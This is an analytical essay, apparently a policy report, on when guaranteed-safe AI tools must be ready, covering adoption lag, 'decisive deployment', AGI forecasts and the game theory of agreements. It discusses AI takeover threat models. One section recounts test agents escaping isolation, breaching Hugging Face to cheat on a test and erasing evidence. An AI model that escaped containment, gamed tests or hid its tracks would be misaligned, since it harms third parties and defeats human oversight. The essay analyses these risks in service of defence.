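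### A cut-off or a rising cost of delay

If the deadline is the day AI becomes dangerous in cybersecurity, it has passed. Taken literally, the argument from adoption lag then wrongly implies that a firewall finished in 2034 is worthless and that ARIA should stop paying for one. Attackers will still be trying to get into waterworks in 2034, and a company that can keep them out from then on is better off.

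The deadline can be either of two kinds of date, which should not be treated as one. The first is a cut-off, after which the tools are useless. The second is the point from which each further year of delay does more damage than the last. Let T = R + L be the date when the tools reach coverage. With a cut-off at D, their benefit is some amount B if T ≤ D, and zero otherwise. With rising damage, let h(t) be the damage expected in year t without the tools, and c the share of it that they prevent. Their benefit is then c times the sum of h(t) over all the years they are in use.

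Suppose a firewall prevents 60 percent of the damage from cyberattacks on waterworks. Without it, the attacks would do £10 million of damage in 2027, rising by £10 million a year until 2045, when something better replaces the firewall. These numbers are invented, but the dates of coverage are the earlier estimates for a firewall that governments order companies to install.

| Coverage reached | Benefit with a 2026 cut-off | Benefit with a rising cost |
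|---|---|---|
| End of 2034 | 0 | £924 million |
| End of 2038 | 0 | £672 million |

Whether companies take eight years or twelve to adopt the tools makes no difference under the cut-off, but under the rising cost the four extra years cost £252 million in total, from £54 million for the first to £72 million for the last. With a rising cost, then, speeding up adoption is still worth paying for long after the threshold has passed.

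In cybersecurity, the evidence so far suggests that the harm is increasing over time. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, although organisations may also have become better at recognising them. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the recent attacks used familiar weaknesses and that AI had changed their speed, persistence and cost. Attackers have made little visible use of newly discovered flaws. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

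The last premise of the argument changes most, from "the tools must be ready before the deadline by at least the whole adoption lag" to "each year saved, in research or installation, prevents a year's worth of damage". Planners then have to ask how much damage a year of delay causes, and whether the money for a faster rollout would prevent more damage if they spent it on passwords and backups. Those cheaper measures lower h(t), so they also lower the value of the firewall.

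Partial coverage also gains value, at least where the sites are separate. Suppose 30 of the company's 300 pumping stations serve half its customers, and crews can equip two stations a week. The whole job takes 150 weeks, but crews who start with those 30 stations can protect half the customers in 15. The order wouldn't matter if only a complete installation before a cut-off counted. The order matters less for a power grid in which one weak operator can black out the country.

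Even if the harm from delay rises gradually, there may still be a cut-off, because a single attack could do damage that no later firewall could repair. Nobody knows which year that would happen. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 5 percent in every year after 2026. The chance that the firewall arrives in time is then 0.95^8, or 66 percent, if coverage comes at the end of 2034, and 54 percent if it comes at the end of 2038. A planner can therefore treat a cut-off at an unknown date much like a yearly loss, here 5 percent of whatever the firewall would still be worth. The right percentage depends on how likely AI is to do something people can't reverse, which tests of what a model can do in a simulated network don't measure.

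## Decisive deployment as the deadline

A model that can shut down a country's waterworks does no damage until somebody uses that ability or the model uses it unprompted. Even then, engineers can usually restart the pumps. The relevant deadline may therefore be a rarer event called a decisive deployment, which is a use of AI whose results no later safeguard can undo.

Decisive deployment could come before or after full general AI. A narrow system that designs a new virus could do irreversible harm. General AI could also do office work for years without anyone letting it take an irreversible action. Deployment here includes a developer's use of its own unreleased model and uses that nobody intended.

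### Losing influence, gaining power and using it

Decisive deployment is easy to confuse with two older ideas, one of which is the point of no return. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk defines it as the day when people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. That day may come years before any AI controls anything. In one of his examples, a laboratory still has its superhuman system contained, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, competitors will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. In another, fairly weak AI already makes so much money that slowing it down is politically impossible.

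The other idea is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that what counts as such a lead depends on the situation, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the winner has to withstand every later attack. An AI that started a deadly pandemic and then broke down for lack of human maintenance would have done irreversible harm without dominating the world.

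Suppose that in 2030 a government gives up its last serious plan to restrain a powerful AI. In 2032 the AI's owner becomes strong enough to defeat every rival, and in 2034 he uses the AI to seize power permanently. The point of no return is 2030, the decisive strategic advantage begins in 2032, and the decisive deployment happens in 2034. If the owner had never used his advantage, there would have been no decisive deployment.

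In the inequality R + L ≤ D, the deadline D should be the date of the decisive deployment, not the point of no return. If the deployment comes in 2034 and a firewall takes seven years to adopt, the firewall must be ready by 2027. A planner who called 2027 the point of no return and used it as the deadline would subtract the seven years twice and conclude that the firewall had to be ready by 2020.

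The point of no return for the waterworks comes later than 2027, because quicker remedies exist. If companies can disconnect their pumping stations from outside networks in three months, people can wait until the autumn of 2033 and still prevent the attack. In general, the last chance comes at D minus the shortest lag of any remedy that would work. Kokotajlo's examples are worse, because people either have no remedy or can't get anyone to use one in time.

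### Why economic growth is a poor warning

Planners may not be able to see a decisive deployment coming in the economic statistics. Some forecasters have dated the arrival of powerful AI by the first year in which world output doubles, but Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the point of no return may come well before growth accelerates. Most of his reasons also apply to decisive deployment.

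He first observes that both events follow from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays. Suppose AI able to transform the economy exists in 2028 and companies need eight years to put it to work. AI able to take over a government arrives in 2030 but needs only one year to do it. The takeover then happens in 2031, five years before the growth statistics change.

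Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a takeover could have a shorter delay than an economic speedup. To speed up the economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, and regulators may hold them back. The AI also has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running as a political faction's secret adviser. An AI with bad aims may at first only need to persuade those in power that the existing safeguards work, which many respected people will probably be saying anyway.

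Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and he takes seriously an objection to it from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

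Christiano also disagrees with the main argument. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, because AI will shorten product development so much that companies can profit from each version before a substantially better one appears. The speed of browser updates supports Christiano. But most of the economy depends at some point on physical equipment, such as pump controllers, which is replaced slowly. Kokotajlo therefore seems right that growth figures could rise too late to serve as a warning, though he claims only that this is reasonably likely.

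### Dalrymple's three phases

Dalrymple's timeline for AI danger depends on whether people can still contain the most capable AI. In an early 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he distinguished three phases. In the first, which he thought was still going on, the main worry is misuse, and developers respond with monitoring and better resistance to manipulation. The second is his critical period, when AI is too dangerous to release or even talk to, but people can still contain it. In the third, containment is hopeless, because an AI might discover science that invalidates the assumptions behind its container and use the discovery before anyone could shut it down. The only protection left would be an AI that behaves well in any situation.

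Guaranteed-safe tools are meant for the middle phase. Gatekeepers and verified containers have to be in use while containment still works, and people have to use those years to prepare for the last phase. One of Dalrymple's examples of this preparation is equipment on every airliner that checks the cabin air for new pathogens. A contained AI could help design the factories that make the equipment, but airlines would still have to certify and install it. The middle phase therefore has to be long enough for a second adoption lag after the AI's design work.

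His median of six or seven years for the middle phase assumes that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold each year. The phase begins with AI much smarter than the most able people and ends with AI smarter than all of humanity working together at a hundred times normal speed. He estimated that getting from one to the other takes six or seven tenfold increases in effective compute, and therefore six or seven years. If effective compute grew a hundredfold each year, the phase would last little more than three years.

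Nobody announces the start of the phase either. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations partly fits Dalrymple's description, although those organisations do talk to the model. The table therefore uses three possible starting dates. It assumes that the phase lasts 6.5 years and that the tools are ready around 2028, when Dalrymple expects a demonstration. This readiness date is generous because a demonstration would still have to be turned into a product. The last three columns show how many years of the middle phase remain when the tools reach coverage.

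| Phase begins | Phase ends | 3-year lag (coverage 2031) | 7-year lag (coverage 2035) | 11-year lag (coverage 2039) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | mid-2032 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| 2028 | mid-2034 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 2030 | mid-2036 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

Even if the number is positive, a decisive deployment could happen before the tools are in use. If the phase begins in 2026 and the lag is three years, people have to manage without the tools for five of the six and a half years. The figures also come from a forecast that is almost two years old, and Dalrymple has since said that he expects AI to change society sooner than he once did.

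### Whether dangerous AI would spread slowly too

All these dates are based on the assumption that the danger does not depend on adoption by the same slow buyers as the safe tools. But if a water company needs ten years to adopt a certified controller, there is no obvious reason it would adopt a dangerous one any faster.

This symmetry objection has a simple mathematical form. Let C be the date when AI becomes able to do something irreversible, and M the time from then until somebody uses it that way. The deadline is then D = C + M, and the slack is

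S = C + M − R − L.

If dangerous AI spreads exactly as slowly as the tools, M equals L and the two cancel out, leaving a slack of C − R. Adoption lag then no longer matters, and the tools only have to be ready before the dangerous ability exists. With tools ready in 2028, a dangerous ability in 2030 and an eight-year lag for both, the slack is plus two years. If somebody uses the dangerous ability immediately, the slack is minus six years.

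The most thorough case for a long M is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because its effects depend on how people use it and not directly on what it can do. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the methods behind today's chatbots.

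Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this delay. They describe a program from the company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already recognised the sepsis. Hospitals that have had this kind of experience will be careful with the next program.

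Even where mistakes are less serious, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. A system that wildly misinterpreted its orders would fail early, and its owners would shut it down.

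Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who spent five months in the White House, makes a related argument about physical equipment. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that superintelligence within 20 years was at least 80 percent likely, but he doubts that an AI could take over the world overnight. He remembers from his time in government how hard it was to get the armed forces to use AI at all. He estimates that connecting all their equipment to a common system will take 15 to 20 years or more, and some American nuclear submarines won't retire until the 2050s.

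His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the armed forces could hand over the decisions without replacing the submarines. This is a good reply, because an old submarine can carry out an order no matter who wrote it. Ball thought handing over the decisions would be unwise and that governments would probably avoid it. He also expects an AI that wanted power to get it the way successful companies do, by creating economic value. Old military hardware would do little to slow that.

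Anton Leicht takes the objection further in *homeostatic ai progress*, suggesting that resistance to the spread of AI also slows its development by lengthening the time between versions and weakening the economic and political reasons to build the next one. If so, C moves later along with M. This effect depends on how much developers need outside customers, so it should be weaker for a laboratory that mainly wants the next model to speed up its own research.

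### Users who need no certificate

The symmetry objection is convincing for AI that somebody has to buy and connect. A grid company can't do irreversible damage with an untested neural network if its regulator won't let it install one, and the regulator will be as slow with that network as with a certified controller.

Attackers use the equipment already in a pumping station, so they don't have to install anything, and older equipment tends to make their work easier. They also need much less reliability. An attacker who fails at two thirds of 300 waterworks has still broken into 100, whereas a sepsis program that misses two thirds of its cases is a failure. Old equipment protects a company only if nobody can reach it from outside, for example because workers turn the valves by hand.

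Attackers face delays too, since they have to learn new methods and find a use for what they steal. They have so far exploited very few of the flaws that Anthropic's work revealed, so M isn't zero for every attacker. But the deadline depends on the fastest attacker, so a long average delay offers no protection if one group acts immediately.

A laboratory faces even less delay in using its own model, because it needs no tender and usually no outside approval. Its engineers can start running a new model as soon as they have trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the risk arises in deployment rather than development, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. They also say regulation could fail if adoption becomes too rapid for regulators to intervene in time. They had seen no example of this in consequential tasks when they wrote.

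### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026), about 700 agents took part, and some tried to hide or erase the evidence.

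The breach had limited effects. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one computer and copied four private collections of code. No person directed them to do this. They were looking for information that would let them cheat on a test OpenAI had given them.

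OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the Hugging Face incident the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models. An internal research model that OpenAI had not offered to any customer was mainly responsible, though the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The main model therefore affected another company before any buyer could have asked for a certificate, and a rule covering only products on sale would have come too late.

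Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the story of an AI acting on its own, pointing out that people decided to switch off the safeguards, as WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports. He is right about who was responsible. But this makes the timing problem worse, because people inside one company could make that decision as part of an ordinary test.

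Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running hundreds of agents with inadequate isolation is a form of deployment. That seems fair, but the symmetry objection relies on a delay before deployment, and counting this use as deployment removes most of that delay. Hospitals and insurers take years to adopt a new model, while its developer may use it on the day it is finished.

The incident wasn't a decisive deployment. Hugging Face and OpenAI contained the intrusion, and OpenAI says the test conditions didn't reflect its normal operations. Nobody can undo the agents' copying of the code, but Hugging Face continued to operate. The incident is evidence that M can be close to zero, but we can learn little from it about whether a quick use of AI would also be irreversible.

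The case is also slightly encouraging for defenders. WTOP News reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to fight the intrusion, and that its co-founder Thomas Wolf wants defenders to get nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes. A software company can adopt a downloadable defence that quickly, but a water company that has to install firewalls at 300 pumping stations can't.

Guaranteed-safe tools might have helped most at OpenAI. The verified container in Dalrymple's plan is meant to prevent this kind of escape. Its proof would have to cover every service the agents could reach, which is difficult in a research laboratory where the equipment keeps changing. But OpenAI could install such a container without waiting for other companies, so the adoption lag might be a year or two instead of ten, and the main question for this use is when the container will be ready.

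### Recognising the event in time

Decisive deployment is the deadline that best fits the purpose of the tools. A firewall that arrives after a capability threshold is still useful, but it can't restore what people have already lost to a decisive deployment.

Nobody can put a date on decisive deployment. Evaluators can test whether a model reaches a threshold for a single capability, and forecasters have definitions of general AI, though they dispute them. Whether a use of AI is decisive also depends on its victims. The same attack could ruin a country whose waterworks all use one kind of controller but cause only minor disruption in a country with spare pumps and trained staff. Each waterworks that installs a firewall may therefore make a decisive attack less likely, even before all the others have done so.

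Even the people closest to an event may not recognise it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the agents had finished, and Hugging Face had reported an intrusion the week before OpenAI announced its cause. OpenAI at first regarded the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that the difficulty of the tasks had led the models to use methods their developers didn't want. If a developer needs weeks to understand a limited incident that has already happened, it probably can't predict which use of its next model will be irreversible.

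There may also be no single event that marks the deadline. Kokotajlo admits that people could lose their influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. Suppose a water company has 200 employees who can run its pumps by hand, and needs 60 of them in an emergency. It introduces AI controllers and stops replacing these employees as they retire, at a rate of 20 a year. After seven years it has 60 left, and after eight it can no longer do without the AI. No single retirement looks decisive, and the company may not discover the problem until it tries to switch the controllers off.

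Where somebody decides on each deployment, a regulator can set a condition instead of a deadline. It could require the company to keep 60 trained people and working manual valves until a certified gatekeeper is in place. The company could then reverse the deployment of the controllers however long certification took. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reversible actions as a general principle for automated systems. But attackers won't comply with such a condition, and a laboratory can break it by accident, as OpenAI's test showed. In those cases, a planner has to work with a yearly probability, and there is still very little evidence for choosing one.

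## Full general AI as the deadline

Hardly anyone publishes forecasts of the first irreversible use of AI, but many people forecast the arrival of full general AI (AGI), which would match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Their dates run from 2027 to 2050, partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they use one name for different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, from a new ability in one system to the death of everyone on Earth.

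### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, defines several AI milestones. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The group uses "AGI" only for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that writes all of a laboratory's code could still be a poor lawyer, so these milestones may be years apart.

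In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of the automated coder arriving at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. In the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts hold only if nobody deliberately slows development very much.

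OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. This is a company's goal for a research tool, so planners can learn little from it about when AI could replace an accountant.

As of 26 July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put the arrival of "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. A system counts as weakly general if it passes a fixed set of tests, including school mathematics and an old video game. The stricter definition also requires skill with a robot. A system could therefore meet the weaker definition and still be unable to run a waterworks. It could also do every office job in the country but fail the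 stricter definition because it couldn't assemble a model car.

The latest dates come from the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, which answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition of AGI is AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80 percent likely. Combining the experts' two figures gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, though this calculation is rough because it multiplies medians.

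Surveys of AI researchers have produced even later dates. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, cites one in which researchers gave a 50 percent chance of automating AI research by 2060, and of automating all human labour only in the 2100s. In October 2026, by contrast, 22.3 percent of 103 researchers told the news site Cybernews that AGI already exists, and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews asked about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much easier standard to meet than beating top experts at nearly everything. The survey was small, but it shows how little researchers would agree on whether the deadline had passed.

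Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told a magazine in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he suggests testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Most professionals would fail that test, so an AI could replace them without qualifying as AGI.

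### The evidence behind the November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

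Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use for AI's contribution. Their simplest method extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. An extrapolation from employees' own reports of how productive AI makes them gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the factor of 1.7, the median date was February 2027.

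The model's result deserves caution because less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive version, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4 percent. The forecasters say they don't yet know why the model was wrong, so its predictions about what happens next may also be wrong.

The factor is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. With 1.4, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

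Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people act to slow development. He reports that Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. These judgements come from a few people who read the same report, so their agreement counts for less than if each had separate evidence.

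### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

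Todd includes his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers about when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, but mathematicians haven't formally validated the result.

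Another sceptical argument has also weakened. In 2024, Kannegieter argued against AGI by 2027 partly because the best model scored 43 percent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, has since verified scores above 97 percent on them. This is a reason to think the expert panel's median of 2050 is too late, especially since the panel answered before METR published its report.

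Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do but correctly expected that it wouldn't yet have large effects on output or employment. A deadline defined by AI's abilities is therefore more likely to come early than one defined by its widespread use.

Individual forecast dates also change a great deal. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, their scenario of a very rapid takeoff, and later raised this to about 75 percent. At the start of 2026, Lifland's date for AGI was January 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A water company that planned by his forecast would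 have thought in January that it had nine years, but by November it might have had only one.

### The latest date on which the tools could be ready

The latest date the tools can be ready and still be adopted in time is the forecast date minus the adoption lag. The table shows this date for lags of two, five and ten years. The forecast dates are the end of Hassabis's range and, for the superhuman AI researcher, the end of 2027.

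| Forecast or goal | Date | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | End of 2025 | End of 2022 | End of 2017 |
| OpenAI's goal: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | March 2026 | March 2023 | March 2018 |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | August 2028 | August 2026 | August 2023 | August 2018 |
| Hassabis: AGI | End of 2029 | End of 2027 | End of 2024 | End of 2019 |
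| Metaculus: first general AI system | October 2032 | October 2030 | October 2027 | October 2022 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts' AGI | 2050 | 2048 | 2045 | 2040 |

ARIA's programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. If its toolkit were ready then, four of the eighteen combinations would leave time to spare. Three use the experts' date of 2050. The fourth combines a two-year lag with Metaculus's date of October 2032 and leaves almost three years. With a two-year lag, adoption would leave no time to spare before Hassabis's date, and with a five-year lag it would come a few months after October 2032.

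Most of these dates are medians, so the forecasters think the event is about as likely to come before the date as after it. Someone who wants a 90 percent chance of being in time needs to aim for a much earlier date than the one in the table.

The toolkit also won't be ready as soon as the programme ends, because Ammann still has to arrange its upkeep after 2027. If that takes two more years, a two-year adoption lag leaves only about ten months before the October 2032 date, and a five-year lag misses it by more than two years. The three combinations that use 2050 still leave at least a decade.

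Some parts of the toolkit could be ready earlier, since it is open source and users needn't wait for all of it. To meet the dates in the first three rows of the table, tools must have been ready by August 2026 at the latest, even with the shortest lag. Anyone planning for those dates has to work with existing tools from other developers, such as seL4, CompCert and the verified encryption libraries.

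### Planning for short and long forecasts

If general AI comes within about three years, the verified firewall for waterworks can't be in place by then, even if ARIA finishes it tomorrow, because adoption would take seven to eleven years. An AI laboratory could still put a verified container around its own models, and a browser maker could deliver verified code in an update. So if the forecast is right and general AI is the deadline, only tools that are adopted quickly can matter.

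One response is to drop the slow applications, as ARIA has partly done. This is attractive because money and skilled people are scarce, and assigning engineers to model a power grid leaves fewer to work on a container that might be ready in time.

The opposite response is to prepare for futures in which AGI arrives later. Kannegieter argued that three years would be too short to develop enough new safety solutions, but that a decade until AGI would mean a decade of progress on safety. On this view, slow applications can help only if AGI arrives later, so planners should put effort into them for that case. He also warned that leaders who believe in a very near deadline could use it to justify almost anything.

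Both responses depend on the same principle, that effort counts only where it can change the outcome. Let p be the chance that general AI comes soon, say in 2030, with 2045 as the alternative. If a project lowers the chance of disaster by s percentage points in the short case and l points in the long case, its expected value is

p·s + (1 − p)·l.

Suppose a verified container lowers the risk by 3 points in the short case and 1 point in the long case, where others would probably have built one anyway. The firewall does nothing in the short case and lowers the risk by 8 points in the long case. If the short case has a 60 percent probability, the container lowers the risk by 2.2 points on average and the firewall by 3.2, so the firewall is the better choice even though the short case is more likely. The container becomes better only when that probability exceeds 70 percent. These numbers are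 invented, but they show why a belief in short timelines isn't enough to decide which tool to build.

But the calculation has a flaw that favours the slow project. If general AI comes in 2045 and the firewall takes eight years to install, the firewall can be ready as late as 2037. Postponing the research by three years would then lose nothing, so the 8 points are no reason to start now.

If a tool would reach coverage at time T, a delay of d years turns success into failure only if the deadline falls between T and T + d. A container ready at the end of 2027 that takes two years to adopt reaches coverage at the end of 2029, so a one-year delay matters only if the deadline falls in 2030. For a firewall ready at the same time that takes eight years to adopt, a one-year delay matters only if the deadline falls in 2036. A planner who gives 2030 a 10 percent chance and 2036 a 3 percent chance should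 work on the container first, unless the firewall would prevent more than about three times as much harm.

This comparison leaves out the chance of general AI before the end of 2029, because neither tool would be ready in time. Someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely year therefore still has to choose between the projects based on later, perhaps less likely, years. Moving probability from 2036 to 2027 weakens the case for hurrying the firewall but doesn't strengthen the case for hurrying the container, which would be too late for 2027 anyway.

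The rule for delays assumes a strict cut-off. If damage rises gradually, delaying the firewall by a year loses a year of protection whatever happens in 2036, which strengthens the case for starting slow work now. AI will probably make proofs cheaper by 2030, but it won't much shorten the time needed to train assessors or test equipment through a winter. A planner with a small budget for the long case should therefore spend it on those steps and leave most of the proofs for later.

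Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails and has no fallback if the crucial events come later. Hardly any project in this field could pass both tests on its own, but a collection of projects can if some are useful within months and others keep going when the early dates pass without a catastrophe.

### A convenient date and a poor deadline

General AI is a poor deadline because the harms that guaranteed-safe tools are meant to prevent don't depend on it. AI can already take over a hardened network in a simulation, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't general AI by any strict definition. A water company that aimed to be protected by 2050 would be exposed for more than twenty years to attackers who need only the AI of 2026.

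The definitions can also exclude dangerous systems. Under the expert panel's definition, AI that can do everything a professional can but costs twenty times as much isn't AGI. A hospital wouldn't buy it, but a government that wanted to spy on its rivals might. The cost limit helps predict when companies will replace workers, but is little help in predicting when a rich and determined attacker becomes dangerous.

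An automated AI researcher could matter sooner than AI that is good at everything. Lifland and colleagues say companies aren't on course to make an AI researcher share human aims, and that using one with the wrong aims to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the important date is when a laboratory first relies on one. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration METR measured were unreleased, so outsiders might not notice when this happens.

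Other harms would come well after general AI. People can gradually hand over control of a waterworks to AI only after they connect the AI to the pumps, and the slow replacement of old equipment delays that connection too. A certified controller that arrives five years after general AI could still be in time for most pumping stations.

There is still a good case for keeping the arrival of general AI as a planning date. By definition, general AI can do whatever skilled people do at a computer, including breaking into networks, so AI must reach the capability thresholds for those skills by then. A defence that isn't ready by that date is therefore too late, and one that is ready may still be too late because AI could reach those thresholds earlier.

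Full general AI is also roughly the point at which other estimates stop being reliable. The estimates of adoption lag assume human assessors and attackers no better than today's. Once AI matches top experts at nearly everything, it might redesign the firewall in an afternoon or find a flaw in the assumptions behind its proof. Nobody can say which would happen first. Ammann faces a similar limit in ARIA's programme. She leaves open whether to assume that the leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

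Forecasters publish dates for general AI with definitions and conditions, and revise them when the evidence changes. These dates are more useful to a planner if the definition suits the tool. The most relevant event for a verified container at an AI laboratory is the arrival of an automated AI researcher. The expert panel's definition suits a certified grid controller better because it includes a cost limit, and grid companies will be tempted to buy an uncertified AI once it can do an engineer's job cheaply.

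## Whether the deadline can be moved

Planners have to guess when AI could do irreversible harm, but developers and governments partly decide the date. Each year of postponement adds a year of slack and also helps defences that don't rely on proofs, such as spare pumps and trained staff. But a verified firewall for waterworks needs roughly seven to eleven years, so postponing the date by a few weeks makes almost no difference.

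### An agreement to wait

Dalrymple's original plan relied on an agreement among governments and companies to use powerful AI only with guarantees. In Appendix B of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), he uses game theory to work out when such an agreement could last.

Two players, which could be countries or companies, each choose a safe design or mainstream AI. An agreement between them can last without outside enforcement if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither would gain by changing its choice while the other kept to the agreement.

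In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both were cautious, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. In a stag hunt, a player does better by racing only if the other races too. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, gives typical payoffs. Each hunter gets 3 if both hunt the stag and 1 if neither does. If only one hunts it, he gets 0 and the other gets 2. A hunter should therefore hunt the stag if he trusts his partner to do the same, and take the hare if he expects his partner to take one.

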